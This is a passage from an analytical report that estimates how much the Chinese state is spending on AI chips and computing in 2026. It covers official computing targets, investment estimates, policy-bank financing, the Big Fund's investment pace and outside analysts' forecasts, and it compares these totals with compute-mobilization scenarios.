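The computing target of 9,800 exaflops is modest. To meet it, capacity would have to grow by about 40 percent a year from its June 2026 level, after growing by 177 percent in the previous year. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* was that the world's AI compute would grow by 125 percent a year through 2027. Ministries tend to set targets they can beat, so the figure may be a minimum. Still, a ministry that expected the government to mobilize the country for AI would have had little reason to plan for such a sharp slowdown.

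### Four trillion yuan, mostly from companies

On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said that unnamed "relevant institutions" had estimated 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030. Jiang added that companies do most of the investing in computing, according to *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

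Later reports made the estimate sound firmer. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) no longer attributed it to unnamed institutions and said the networks "are expected to receive" the money. By late August, the state broadcaster CCTV (央视) was reporting in *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026) that the NDRC had made the figure "clear". In September, Yicai (第一财经) attributed it to industry experts.

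At the July news conference, Jiang presented investment plans for some networks but only passed on an estimate for computing. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) reports that the government "plans" to invest about 5 trillion yuan each in the power grid and the underground pipes. The state runs the grid and can decide how much to spend on it, but it can only estimate what a company such as Alibaba will spend on servers in 2029.

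Private companies could supply most of the 4 trillion yuan without any new policy. At their combined second-quarter pace of 136 billion yuan a quarter, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend 2.7 trillion over five years, about two-thirds of the estimate, although some of that goes to other things or to data centers abroad.

The state telecom companies are spending much less. China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in its computing network in the first half of 2026, 6.5 billion more than a year earlier, while Tencent's total capital spending reached 52.8 billion in the second quarter alone. China Central Television also reports that computing investment rose by more than 80 percent at China Unicom and 97 percent at China Telecom. If both now spent as much as China Mobile, the three would invest about 94 billion yuan a year. A plan of 400 billion a year would require more than four times that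 amount.

The official word for "companies" includes state-owned ones, so China Mobile's data centers count as company investment even if government bonds pay for them. The two figures therefore can't be assumed to be parts of one budget, with 2 trillion yuan from the state and 2 trillion from private companies. Jiang's remark fits Bloomberg's account of who would run the centers, but it fits less well with bonds and state funds as the main source of money.

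The target of 9,800 exaflops allows a rough check on both sums. Reaching it from the level at the end of 2025 would take the equivalent of 8.2 million more H100s. At Dean's 2026 price of $20,000 each, these would cost 1.1 trillion yuan, or about 1.8 trillion if Chinese buyers pay 60 percent more because of export controls. Two trillion would cover the chips and servers with a little left over. Four trillion would leave more than half for buildings, power supply, data lines and the replacement of old machines, unless that sum is based on China exceeding the target.

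央视 counted more than 150 data-center projects worth over 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026, and Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth 136.1 billion yuan in total in August. Announced totals often include phases that may never happen. 经济参考报 (2026), a Xinhua newspaper, reported that a company plans to invest 26.2 billion yuan at one site in Langfang, near Beijing, but that the first phase costs 3 billion.

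### What Beijing has decided since June

The State Council discussed the computing network again on 11 September. According to 央视, it called for a sensible layout, a bigger role for the market and support for companies that pool resources. In a five-year plan issued on 23 October, the Party's commission for cybersecurity and informatization called for faster construction of the integrated network and research into computing in space, 每日经济新闻 reported. Neither report includes a funding figure.

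On 5 November, the NDRC told government departments to speed up supporting policies for the six networks and to prepare a work plan for 2027. The details were evidently still unsettled five months after Bloomberg's story. None of these announcements confirms the 2 trillion yuan, the bond financing or the 80 percent share for Chinese technology.

Wu Yaping, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, has argued against heavy state financing of computing networks. Wu told 每日经济新闻 that the government should pay for flood control and irrigation, which earn nothing, but that companies should in principle invest in computing networks at their own risk, because the networks can charge their users. A plan financed mainly by government bonds would go against this advice, though the NDRC may not follow it.

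The government's project money for 2026 also went mostly to fields other than computing. The NDRC and other ministries assigned 800 billion yuan to 1,417 major projects. 第一财经 names Yangtze ecology, transport, city pipes, water projects and a trade corridor in western China as fields that received money. City pipes received 160 billion yuan from the special bonds. The list is not exhaustive, so it could omit some computing projects. But if computing had already received 200 billion yuan, it would have been a larger item than city pipes, and officials eager to promote the network would surely have mentioned it.

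Jiang gave the example of a supercomputing hub already running in Zhengzhou, in central China, with 60,000 Chinese AI chips. Even if each chip matched an H100, which most Chinese chips do not, the hub would have 3 percent of the computing power that the Tianwan site in *AI 2027* reaches by February 2027.

### The 800-billion-yuan policy-finance tool

Beijing's policy banks can get money to projects much faster. In September 2025 the NDRC introduced a 500 billion yuan "new policy-based financing instrument", and the government raised the amount to 800 billion yuan ($119 billion) for 2026. That money is separate from the 800 billion yuan that went to the 1,417 projects. Each of the three policy banks runs a dedicated fund that supplies part of the capital a project needs before other lenders will join, according to *China Starts Deploying USD119.3 Billion Through New Financing Tool* (Du, 2026).

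Suppose a company wants to build a data center for 1 billion yuan. Its bank will lend 800 million, but only if the project has 200 million of its own capital. The company has 120 million, so it is 80 million short. A policy bank's fund can put in the missing 80 million, either by buying shares or through a shareholder loan, which it can recover at an agreed time or once the project meets certain conditions. The bank then releases its 800 million and construction begins, so the fund's 80 million has helped start a project worth 12.5 times as much.

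Zhang Xu, an analyst at Everbright Securities, assumes that each yuan from the tool supports about 13 yuan of total investment, which turns 800 billion yuan into the headline figure of 10 trillion. Most of the 10 trillion would be bank loans and the owners' own money. Some of the projects would have gone ahead without help, a little later or with more expensive capital. Only the 800 billion should count as state investment, and the state can expect to recover part of it.

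The tool draws very little on the government budget. The central bank can lend the policy banks long-term money at low rates, and the policy banks invest it. Yao (2026) of Reuters calls the program "quasi-fiscal" for this reason. The tool fills the funding gap at the start of a project, while local governments' special bonds provide long-term, low-cost finance during construction, according to China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025).

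The Agricultural Development Bank made the first payment of the 2026 round on 1 September, putting 300 million yuan into a pumped-storage power station in Zhejiang. The China Development Bank then paid 460 million yuan to a battery factory, a maker of nickel-chromium materials and a transport project. About a dozen projects had received money by 9 September. None of the four identified projects makes chips or provides computing power.

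Zhang Lin, of the Far East Credit Rating Research Institute, expects AI to receive more money than in earlier rounds. This year's funding is weighted toward new energy, the digital economy, AI and low-altitude aviation, whereas previous rounds went mainly to infrastructure. No total for chips or computing is available.

The best-known case so far is the 14 percent stake that a national policy-finance vehicle took in Hua Hong's Wuxi factory company in October 2026. The stake corresponds to about $584 million of registered capital (4 billion yuan at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), some of which may not yet have been paid in. If the money came from the 2026 round, as the date suggests, the stake accounts for 0.5 percent of that round.

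If chips and AI received a tenth of the tool's 800 billion yuan, that would be 80 billion yuan, about six times the value of all known deals by Big Fund III, its sub-funds and the national AI fund. The money would also arrive sooner than Big Fund III's. Zhang Xu thought the policy banks could pay out the full 800 billion within one or two months, judging by their pace in 2025. Two and a half years after Big Fund III was registered, its known deals amount to 4 percent of its capital.

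The Chinese state can therefore pay out money as fast as *AI 2027* assumes. In the autumn of 2026 it used its fastest instrument to support growth, and AI was one of several industries that could apply.

### Longer-term promises

The national venture capital guidance fund has a longer horizon. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reported that in March 2025 the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, said the fund would bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is about 1 trillion yuan, or an average of 50 billion yuan a year. AI will get only part of this, because the fund backs advanced technology in general. The total is also only a hope, since it depends on how much other investors contribute. The fund began operating in 2025, but its three-tier structure slows the flow of money.

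In September 2026 the state-owned Bank of China and partners in insurance, leasing and asset management pledged at least 300 billion yuan of financing for the computing industry by 2030, including support for at least 100 important data centers, 经济参考报 reported. Most of this will presumably be loans and leases that customers must repay. These contain no subsidy if they are made at market rates, although the bank may accept more risk than a private lender would.

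### How firm each program is

| Status in early December 2026 | Program | Sum, in yuan | Known share for chips or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, in part | Policy-finance tool, 2026 round | 800 billion | Probably the Wuxi stake, about 4 billion |
| Approved and assigned to projects | Major-project list for 2026 | 800 billion | Not among the named fields |
| Approved, no investment sum | Computing as one of six networks | – | – |
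| Approved as a target | MIIT's plan for information infrastructure, to 2030 | 3.8 trillion | Includes mobile networks and broadband |
| Launched, most money still to raise | Venture capital guidance fund, over 20 years | About 1 trillion | Part, for AI in general |
| Pledged by banks | Bank of China's computing initiative, to 2030 | At least 300 billion | All, mostly as loans and leases |
| Estimated | Investment in the computing network, 2026–2030 | 4 trillion | All, mostly from companies |
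| Drafted, according to unnamed officials | National data-center plan | About 2 trillion | All |
| Rumored | Government bonds as its main financing | – | – |

A budget is the strongest evidence that money will move, since ministries have to account for it, but it can be vague about where the money ends up. Xinhua's *China channels 755-billion-yuan central budget investment to underpin livelihoods, growth* (2026) reports that Beijing had "disbursed" all of its central budget investment for the year by the end of July. 第一财经's Chinese report on the same money uses the verb 下达, which means that the central government has passed the funds down to lower levels of government. A province may still hold them for months before paying a builder.

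Planning documents are much better evidence of priorities than of spending. Officials take their targets seriously, so the 9,800-exaflop target deserves more weight than any of the investment totals. Totals that no single body is responsible for have been unreliable in the past, as with the NDRC official's 2022 forecast for Eastern Data, Western Computing. The 4-trillion estimate is more likely to prove right only because private companies are already spending so much.

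Unnamed officials can reveal a plan months before the government publishes it, and Bloomberg's story probably describes a real draft. But a ministry may request far more than the Ministry of Finance will give it, and an official may leak a large figure to help win approval. Such a report is most reliable about the plan's direction, in this case a state-run network with mostly Chinese chips, and least reliable about the total amount and who will pay.

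The bond financing will be the easiest part to check. If the government assigns special bonds to data centers in 2027, computing should be named among the fields they support, as city pipes were in 2026. Without those bonds, most of the 2 trillion yuan will have to come from the telecom companies' own profits and from bank loans.

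## Studies of earlier state funds: how fast they spent and what they achieved

The first two phases of the Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 204.15 billion in 2019. They invested at most about 28 billion and 34 billion yuan a year on average, respectively. Big Fund III has slightly more capital than both combined, but its known deals total only 13.6 billion yuan after 23 months of operation. This delay has a precedent, since some of phase I's main factory deals also came about two years after its founding.

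### What the first two phases bought

Phase I of the Big Fund put about 67 percent of its investments into chip factories, 17 percent into design, 10 percent into packaging and 6 percent into equipment and materials. Phase II put about 75 percent into factories and roughly 10 percent into equipment, parts and materials.

China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* lists SMIC and the memory maker YMTC among phase I's main investments. According to SEMI China, phase I bought 32 percent of SMIC North, a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC, in two steps in 2016 and 2017. In January 2018 it took 27 percent of SMIC South, an advanced-production company that Big Fund III agreed to invest in in 2025. Its smaller investments included makers of silicon wafers, raw silicon and polishing fluid.

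Phase I also invested in local chip funds in Beijing and Shanghai and in funds it ran jointly with large companies. Those funds passed the money on to chip makers later, so companies received cash somewhat more slowly than phase I's pace of investment suggests.

In October 2023, phase II invested in a car-chip subsidiary of the packaging company JCET and in the memory company ChangXin Xinqiao. TrendForce's *With two October Investments, Big Fund Phase II Commits Nearly 19 Billion* (2023) puts the total at nearly 19 billion yuan. Unless that figure includes other investors' money, phase II committed more in that month than all of Big Fund III's known deals are worth.

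### The arrests and the share sales

Corruption cases have brought down several Big Fund executives since July 2022. Ding Wenwu, the fund's former general manager, and Lu Jun, the former president of its management company, were still awaiting trial in 2026, according to China Policy.

Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported a series of share sales in early 2026, as the fund's earlier phases began to exit their investments. According to China Policy's summary of Caixin's reporting, the fund planned to sell up to 2 percentage points of its 5.73 percent stake in the chip designer Anlogic and up to 3 points of its 15.49 percent stake in a Shanghai wafer maker. It had already cut its stake in Suzhou Centec from 14.6 to 14 percent and in Telink from 6.93 to 5.97 percent.

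When a fund sells existing shares on the stock market, another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. The fund also kept most of each of these four stakes, and Big Fund III was buying into other chip companies at the same time. China Policy therefore goes too far when it interprets the sales as a message that a decade of subsidies is ending and that companies must now stand alone. Anlogic may still find it harder to raise money, since it expected to lose 230 to 280 million yuan in 2025 and can no longer count on its state shareholder to buy more shares.

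### How the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder

The largest recent change in the Big Fund's holdings came in June 2026, when SMIC completed its purchase of the 49 percent of SMIC North that it did not already own. SMIC paid the five sellers, all state-backed funds or companies, with 547 million new shares and no cash. The deal made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* (Cao, 2026).

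SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, a January 2026 circular to shareholders, identifies the seller of the SMIC North stake as Big Fund phase I, founded in September 2014. Phase I exchanged its 32 percent stake in SMIC North for 357.3 million new SMIC shares, worth 26.5 billion yuan at the agreed price. Its stake in SMIC as a whole rose from 4.50 to 8.39 percent, and it may not sell the new shares for 12 months.

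The deal is weak evidence that Beijing relies on the Big Fund to finance the chip industry's expansion, though Cao writes that it underscores this reliance. SMIC already controlled the factory and included it in its accounts, and the share exchange did not pay for any machines. SMIC gained the right to all of the subsidiary's profit, which rose from 585 million yuan in 2023 to 1.68 billion in 2024.

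The agreed terms favored the state sellers. Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit for $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025) reports that an appraiser valued SMIC North at 82.9 billion yuan, about 98 percent above its book value. The new shares cost 74.20 yuan each, the lowest price the rules allowed. On 29 December 2025, when the parties settled the final terms, SMIC's shares closed in Shanghai at 122.50 yuan. At that price the sellers' new shares were worth 67 billion yuan, while the agreed value of what they sold was 40.6 billion. SMIC's other shareholders bore the difference because their share of the company shrank. The sellers' gain isn't certain, since the price could fall before they can sell.

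On the same day, SMIC announced a separate deal that did bring in new capital. Big Fund III and others agreed to add about $3.6 billion to SMIC South's registered capital, according to Zhitong Finance. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) describes the two deals as buying profits and bringing in state capital at the same time. Only the SMIC South deal belongs in a count of new state money for chip production.

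### Did state investors choose good AI companies?

The broadest study of Chinese state funds, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), covers far more than chips. It examined 1,863 government funds with data up to mid-2023. Because much of the money passes through other funds, the researchers used shareholder records to follow it through up to four layers, stopping at any company that makes goods or services. The tracing covered 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies, and accounted for more than 90 percent of the amount invested. They then compared the results with 331,302 records of private investment.

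The study's best-known number is $912 billion over a decade. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one passage as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, it equals about 6.6 trillion yuan, close to the 6.44 trillion yuan in commitments that Zero2IPO counted at the end of 2024. The study also used Zero2IPO's data, so the $912 billion is more likely capital that investors had promised or paid in than money that had reached companies.

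AI companies received $184 billion, or 23 percent of the investment. The 23 percent is probably a share of the roughly $800 billion that the researchers could trace to companies, since $184 billion is only 20 percent of $912 billion. The researchers defined AI broadly. They searched the business descriptions of registered companies for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found about 1.4 million AI companies. Only 9,623 of these, fewer than 1 percent, received any of the money, although SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford University research center, implies that all 1.4 million did.

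At the time of investment, the AI companies private investors chose had produced three times as much software as those government funds chose. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total.

A higher growth rate among state-backed companies does not by itself show that officials chose better than private investors. Suppose a state-backed company has written 2 programs when it gets its money and later reaches 12, while a privately backed one goes from 6 to 30. The state-backed company has grown by 500 percent and the privately backed one by 400 percent, but the privately backed one has added more than twice as many programs.

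Both government and private investors did better with local companies. A fund's local companies started with about as much software as its distant ones but produced more afterward, perhaps because fund managers knew things about nearby companies that don't appear in a database. Government funds were more common in poorer inland provinces, where private investors were scarce.

Of the 4,115 AI companies that had both government and private investors, about 71 percent got government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly than when it had invested through another fund, and the difference was larger for companies with little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors learn from a direct purchase which companies fit the government's plans. This is plausible because a policy change in China can determine whether a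 business succeeds or fails.

But government funds may invest at an earlier stage, in which case private investors would invest later even if they ignored what officials did. The 71 percent also leaves out state-backed AI companies that had attracted no private money by 2023, which were 5,508 of the 9,623, or 57 percent.

The study cannot show what would have happened without the state's money, because officials did not choose companies at random. The same pattern would appear whether the money made companies grow or the fund was good at picking promising ones. State backing may also bring government customers, who would raise a company's output whether or not its technology was good. The number of programs is a poor measure for a chip factory, which may be very important even if it writes little software. The researchers say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justified the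 cost.

### Targets, money raised and money spent

Many local funds can't raise the money they announce. In early 2020, China's 1,741 guidance funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan and had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent, according to Luong and colleagues. Zero2IPO's count puts the share raised at 62 percent at the end of 2024. Part of the increase comes from a lower combined target, and the two counts may not cover the same funds.

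Outside investors have been especially hard to find. In 2016 the National Audit Office examined 235 government funds in 16 provinces and reported a figure of 15 percent for outside capital. This probably means that outside investors supplied 15 percent of the money, far below the 70 to 80 percent that most funds aim for, though the translation in Luong and colleagues could also mean that only 15 percent of the funds had attracted any outside capital. One fund manager told a state newspaper in 2018 that a contract to run a 10-billion-yuan fund had collapsed because the local government could not provide its share.

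Money that does come in may sit idle. Zero2IPO's database listed 1,849 guidance funds in 2021, and only 633 of them, about a third, had made an investment. The true share is probably higher, since the database depends on public records. In 2018, auditors had found idle venture funds in a smaller provincial sample.

Slow spending can be better for taxpayers than fast spending, because some managers under pressure to use the money have invested it badly. China Banking News reports that national auditors found government funds in shadow-banking products, which are investments sold outside ordinary bank supervision, because there were too few sound industrial projects. Luong and colleagues cite an audit of the city of Dalian's guidance fund, where 11 of the 15 projects backed by a sub-fund fell short of expectations and 8 were in court when the fund tried to withdraw.

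The local funds' experience is a poor guide to how much the national chip funds can raise. Phase I raised more than its target of 120 billion yuan, and investors have already made binding promises to provide all of Big Fund III's capital. Big Fund III is more likely to share the local funds' trouble finding enough good investments.

### A projection for Big Fund III

No yearly investment figures are available for phases I and II, but the funds' sizes and dates put a rough upper limit on their average spending. If phase I invested its whole 138.7 billion yuan in the five years before phase II began, it averaged 27.7 billion a year. Phase II started in 2019 and was still investing in early 2026, so it spread its 204.15 billion yuan over at least six years, an average of at most 34 billion a year. Either fund could have invested somewhat more by reusing money from share sales.

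Applying these rates to Big Fund III means assuming that it invests either the same number of yuan each year as an earlier phase or the same share of its capital. The table counts from the end of 2024, when Big Fund III began operating, which is more generous than counting from its registration. Sums are in billions of yuan.

| Assumption | Yearly payout | Expected by early December 2026 | Years to invest all 344 billion |
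|---|---|---|---|
| Same yuan as phase I | 27.7 | 53 | 12.4 |
| Same yuan as phase II | 34.0 | 65 | 10.1 |
| Same share of capital as phase II | 57.3 | 110 | 6 |
| Same share of capital as phase I | 68.8 | 132 | 5 |

All four projections are too high. The known deals total 13.6 billion yuan, or about 19.5 billion with a rough estimate for those without a published price. The larger sum is only 37 percent of the lowest projection.

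Funds rarely invest evenly, however, because managers need time to find and negotiate deals. A simple alternative is to assume that yearly investment rises linearly from zero. After t years of a T-year program, the fund would then have invested (t/T)² of its capital. At t = 1.92 years, a five-year program would have invested 15 percent by now, or 51 billion yuan. A ten-year program would have invested 3.7 percent, or 12.6 billion, which is close to the known total. The larger estimate of 19.5 billion fits a program of about eight years.

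On those two paths, Big Fund III would pay out 17 to 27 billion yuan in 2027 and 24 to 38 billion in 2028, roughly the yearly pace of the earlier phases. This is a reasonable guess but not a firm one, because many spending patterns could fit a single total, and one stake in a large memory factory could add more than 10 billion yuan in a month.

The dates of the main factory deals also suggest that Big Fund III is less of an exception than the table implies.

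| Fund | Factory deal | Date | Months after the fund's founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | SMIC North, first step | May 2016 | 20 |
| Phase I | Second large factory of Huali, part of the Hua Hong group | December 2016 | 27 |
| Phase I | SMIC South | January 2018 | 40 |
| Big Fund III | SMIC South | December 2025 | 19 |
| Big Fund III | Hua Hong's factory in Wuxi | October 2026 | 29 |

Both funds invested in an SMIC subsidiary after about a year and a half and in a Hua Hong factory less than a year later. SEMI China's list may leave out earlier deals, and it does not date phase I's purchase of shares in SMIC itself. Still, it appears to be normal for these funds to start investing in factories late.

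### Caution or a lack of large targets?

Several semiconductor investors expect Big Fund III to be more careful after the corruption cases, according to China Policy. After those cases, an official who approves a bad investment has reason to fear an investigation as well as a loss. The choice of a second management firm for part of the money fits this explanation. The State Council's January 2025 instruction that officials should tolerate normal losses also fits, since it would hardly have been needed if managers were already taking risks freely.

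But the arrests did not stop phase II for long. Global Times' *China’s ‘Big Fund II’ makes intensive investments* (2023) described heavy spending on factories, equipment and materials in March 2023, eight months after the first cases became known. The two large October deals followed, and in December Global Times' *China's Big Fund invests heavily in semiconductors* (2023) reported more investments. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in presenting the fund as active, but TrendForce's report of the October deals supports its account. If fear had been the main cause of slow spending, its effect should have been strongest in 2023.

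The investors also expect Big Fund III to concentrate on materials, equipment and core technologies that China lacks. Companies in these fields, such as Piotech's subsidiary, can use much less money than a factory. A company developing lithography tools needs specialized engineers, precise parts and years of testing, so doubling its budget will not halve the development time.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. At phase I's average pace and with its mix of investments, Big Fund III would have invested 53 billion yuan by now, about 36 billion in factories and 17 billion in everything else. It has actually invested about 10 billion in factories and, with the allowance for deals without a price, 9.5 billion in the rest. Factories therefore account for about three-quarters of the 34 billion yuan shortfall.

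This suggests that the lack of large targets is the main explanation, although caution could also make managers avoid factories. The remaining quarter needs another explanation, since Big Fund III appears to be slow even in the fields it prefers. It may reflect caution, the ordinary delay at the start of a fund, or unreported purchases.

If small targets were holding Big Fund III back, its payouts should rise quickly after the Wuxi deal as it buys into more factories. If managers are instead afraid of approving large sums, factory deals should remain rare even though chip makers keep expanding.

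## Estimates of the total, compared with the mobilization scenarios

In 2026, Chinese state bodies and state-owned companies are putting an estimated 92 billion to 373 billion yuan ($14 billion to $55 billion at 6.8 yuan to the dollar) into AI chips and computing, based on known payouts, company plans and the pace of earlier funds. That is 0.07 to 0.27 percent of China's 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each reached about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak. Private Chinese companies are spending much more than the state. The range is wide mainly because local governments publish little about what they pay out. One bank's estimate for 2025 puts the state's contribution higher.

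### What outside analysts count

The most quoted estimate of the government's share comes from Bank of America. In June 2025 the bank forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, up to 48 percent more than in 2024, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). It expected the government to invest up to 400 billion yuan, the major internet companies up to 172 billion, and telecom operators and special-purpose bonds to supply the rest.

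Bank of America's "government" category excludes local governments' special-purpose bonds and spending by the three big state-owned telecom operators. Adding both brings state-directed spending to between 428 and 528 billion yuan, or 0.31 to 0.38 percent of GDP, almost as much as the two American programs.

The estimate of 400 billion yuan is probably too high for chips and computing alone. Matty Zhao, who co-heads the bank's research on Chinese shares, said that a larger share of AI capital would go into data-center construction and energy infrastructure in China than in America. If the estimate includes power plants and grid connections, it covers more than chips and computing. It was also a forecast made halfway through the year. Reuters found only 12.4 billion yuan of state purchases for computing centers in roughly the first half of 2025. That count left out a lot, but if the state were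 spending 400 billion yuan a year, it would have left out more than nine-tenths of the spending.

Other analysts start from companies' accounts and plans. A team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the large internet companies and the three telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, up 179.9 billion, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, surveys 13 companies: three internet companies, the three telecom operators, Huawei, two AI developers and four data-center operators. It projects 932 billion yuan of AI capital spending in 2026, up 103 percent, which implies about 459 billion in 2025. ByteDance is not among the 13, but the forecast evidently includes it, because Rhodium Group calls ByteDance's larger budget the biggest contributor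 to growth in 2026.

The two company-based figures for 2025 are close, and both suggest that Bank of America's forecast of private companies' investment was too low. Alibaba alone invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. That would leave 46 billion of Bank of America's 172 billion for Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and all other private companies.

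Estimates of spending in 2026 vary with the companies they cover. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Capital Group, an American investment firm, expects major Chinese technology companies to spend $118 billion, up from $57 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects about $100 billion from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. In late 2025 it had predicted just over $70 billion for China's leading internet companies.

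Bank of America's newer, longer-range forecast is for $1.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure and 35 to 45 gigawatts of new data centers from 2026 to 2030, according to 中金在线's *美银：预计2026至2030年中国AI基础设施资本开支达1.5万亿美元* (2026). The spending is two and a half times the 4 trillion yuan that a planning official cited for the national computing network over the same years.

| Estimate | Period | Billion yuan | Whose spending it counts |
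|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 2025 | 600–700 | Government, internet and telecom companies, special-purpose bonds |
| Zhang Yu | 2025 | 490 | Internet companies, state telecom companies |
| Rhodium Group | 2025 | 459 (calculated) | Internet, telecom and data-center companies, Huawei, AI developers |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | 932 | The same |
| Capital Group | 2026 | About 800 | Large technology companies |
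| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | About 680 | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu |
| Bank of America | 2026–2030 | About 2,040 a year | AI infrastructure |

Only Bank of America's 2025 forecast gives a separate figure for government spending. The company-based estimates leave out chip funds, vouchers and data centers that cities build themselves, and they include the telecom operators without separating state from private money. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith et al., 2025), a study for the American research organization RAND, attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology companies, with state support making the industry more competitive. The company figures for 2026 are consistent with this.

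### What the companies spend

The state telecom operators are shifting money from mobile networks to computing. *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (Ning, 2026) reports that China Mobile plans to spend 37.8 billion yuan on computing networks in 2026, 62.4 percent more than in 2025. China Unicom plans to devote about 35 percent of a 50-billion-yuan budget to computing. China Telecom spent around a quarter of its 80.4-billion-yuan total on computing in 2025. For 2026, it plans to reduce the total to 73 billion yuan but sharply increase spending on AI computing (Caixin Global, 2026).

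The next table gives spending in billions of yuan. The figures for the telecom operators cover only computing, while those for the private companies cover all capital spending, including some unrelated to AI.

| Company | Period | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Full year | 23.3 (calculated) | 37.8 (planned) |
| China Telecom | Full year | About 20 | 20 to 40 (estimated) |
| China Unicom | Full year | – | About 17.5 (planned) |
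| ByteDance | Full year | Less than 160 | At least 200 (planned) |
| Alibaba | April to June | 38.7 (calculated) | 67.7 |
| Tencent | April to June | 19.1 (calculated) | 52.8 |

The upper estimate for China Telecom assumes that its computing investment keeps growing as fast as in the first half of 2026, when it rose by 97 percent. On these figures, the three operators will spend 75 to 95 billion yuan on computing in 2026, about a tenth of Rhodium Group's total. China Mobile had invested 15.6 billion yuan, or 41 percent of its yearly plan, by the end of June, so it would have to invest more in the second half to meet the plan.

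The three operators' combined capital budgets are falling, from about 286 billion yuan in 2025 to 260 billion in 2026. If Beijing had ordered a crash program through these companies, it would probably have let them invest more. The draft plan for a national data-center network calls for 400 billion yuan a year, and the same companies would run most of the centers. Even if they stopped building mobile networks and spent their entire 2026 budgets on the plan, they would fall 140 billion yuan short of that annual figure.

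ByteDance's capital budget alone is more than twice what the three operators will spend on computing. The company first planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, half of it on AI chips, according to *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (Pandaily, 2025). In May it raised the plan by at least 25 percent, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026).

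Sources differ somewhat on the totals for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Rhodium Group counts 208 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, while the 64.7 billion Lee gives for the first quarter and the 126 billion the investment bank Jefferies gives for the second add up to 191 billion. Part of the gap may come from Tencent, whose second-quarter capital spending Rhodium Group puts at 59 billion. Tencent also made 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments that quarter. These do not count as capital spending, so its accounts can understate how much cash it has committed to computing.

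If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu kept up their second-quarter pace, they would spend around 460 billion yuan over the year. Adding at least 200 billion from ByteDance and about 85 billion from the telecom operators brings the total to roughly 750 billion. The remaining 180 billion in Rhodium Group's forecast would have to come from Huawei, smaller companies and faster spending in the second half of the year. The forecast is plausible but leaves little room for delays.

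### State spending in 2026

The table counts money in the year it reaches a company or project. It leaves out transfers between funds, as well as bank loans to companies whose purchases it already includes. For instance, if China Mobile borrows 1 billion yuan from a state bank to buy servers, the table includes only the server purchase. Sums are in billions of yuan, and the adjacent column shows them as a share of 2025 GDP.

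| Flow | Low case | Share of GDP | High case | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National chip and AI funds | 3 | 0.002% | 34 | 0.02% |
| Local subsidies, purchases and funds | 14 | 0.01% | 136 | 0.10% |
| Computing investment by state telecom companies | 75 | 0.05% | 95 | 0.07% |
| Policy finance | 0 | 0% | 80 | 0.06% |
| State companies' shares in DeepSeek | 0 | 0% | 28 | 0.02% |
| Total | 92 | 0.07% | 373 | 0.27% |

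For the national funds, the low case covers only this year's purchases with a reported price. It excludes the factory stakes in Wuxi and SMIC South because the funds may not have paid for them yet. The high case assumes that Big Fund III and its sub-funds invest at phase II's highest annual rate, in yuan, which is well above what the known deals support.

Local spending is the least certain estimate. Its low case adds three items: the 12.4 billion yuan of government purchases for computing centers that Reuters reported for about half of 2025; half of the announced voucher budgets; and a year of first-time investments in chips and AI by Shanghai's sub-funds, at their early 2026 pace. Government purchases may well have fallen since Beijing restricted small computing projects, so the low case uses half a year of purchases as a cautious figure for all of 2026.

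The high case for local spending starts from the $184 billion that Beraja and colleagues traced from government funds to AI companies over about a decade, or about 132 billion yuan a year. That total includes national funds, so the high case subtracts 34 billion yuan a year to avoid counting them twice. It then adds 25 billion yuan for government purchases, the full voucher budgets, and 11 billion yuan for electricity discounts, assuming that 5 gigawatts of data centers pay half of an illustrative price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The resulting estimate is generous because Beraja and colleagues defined AI broadly.

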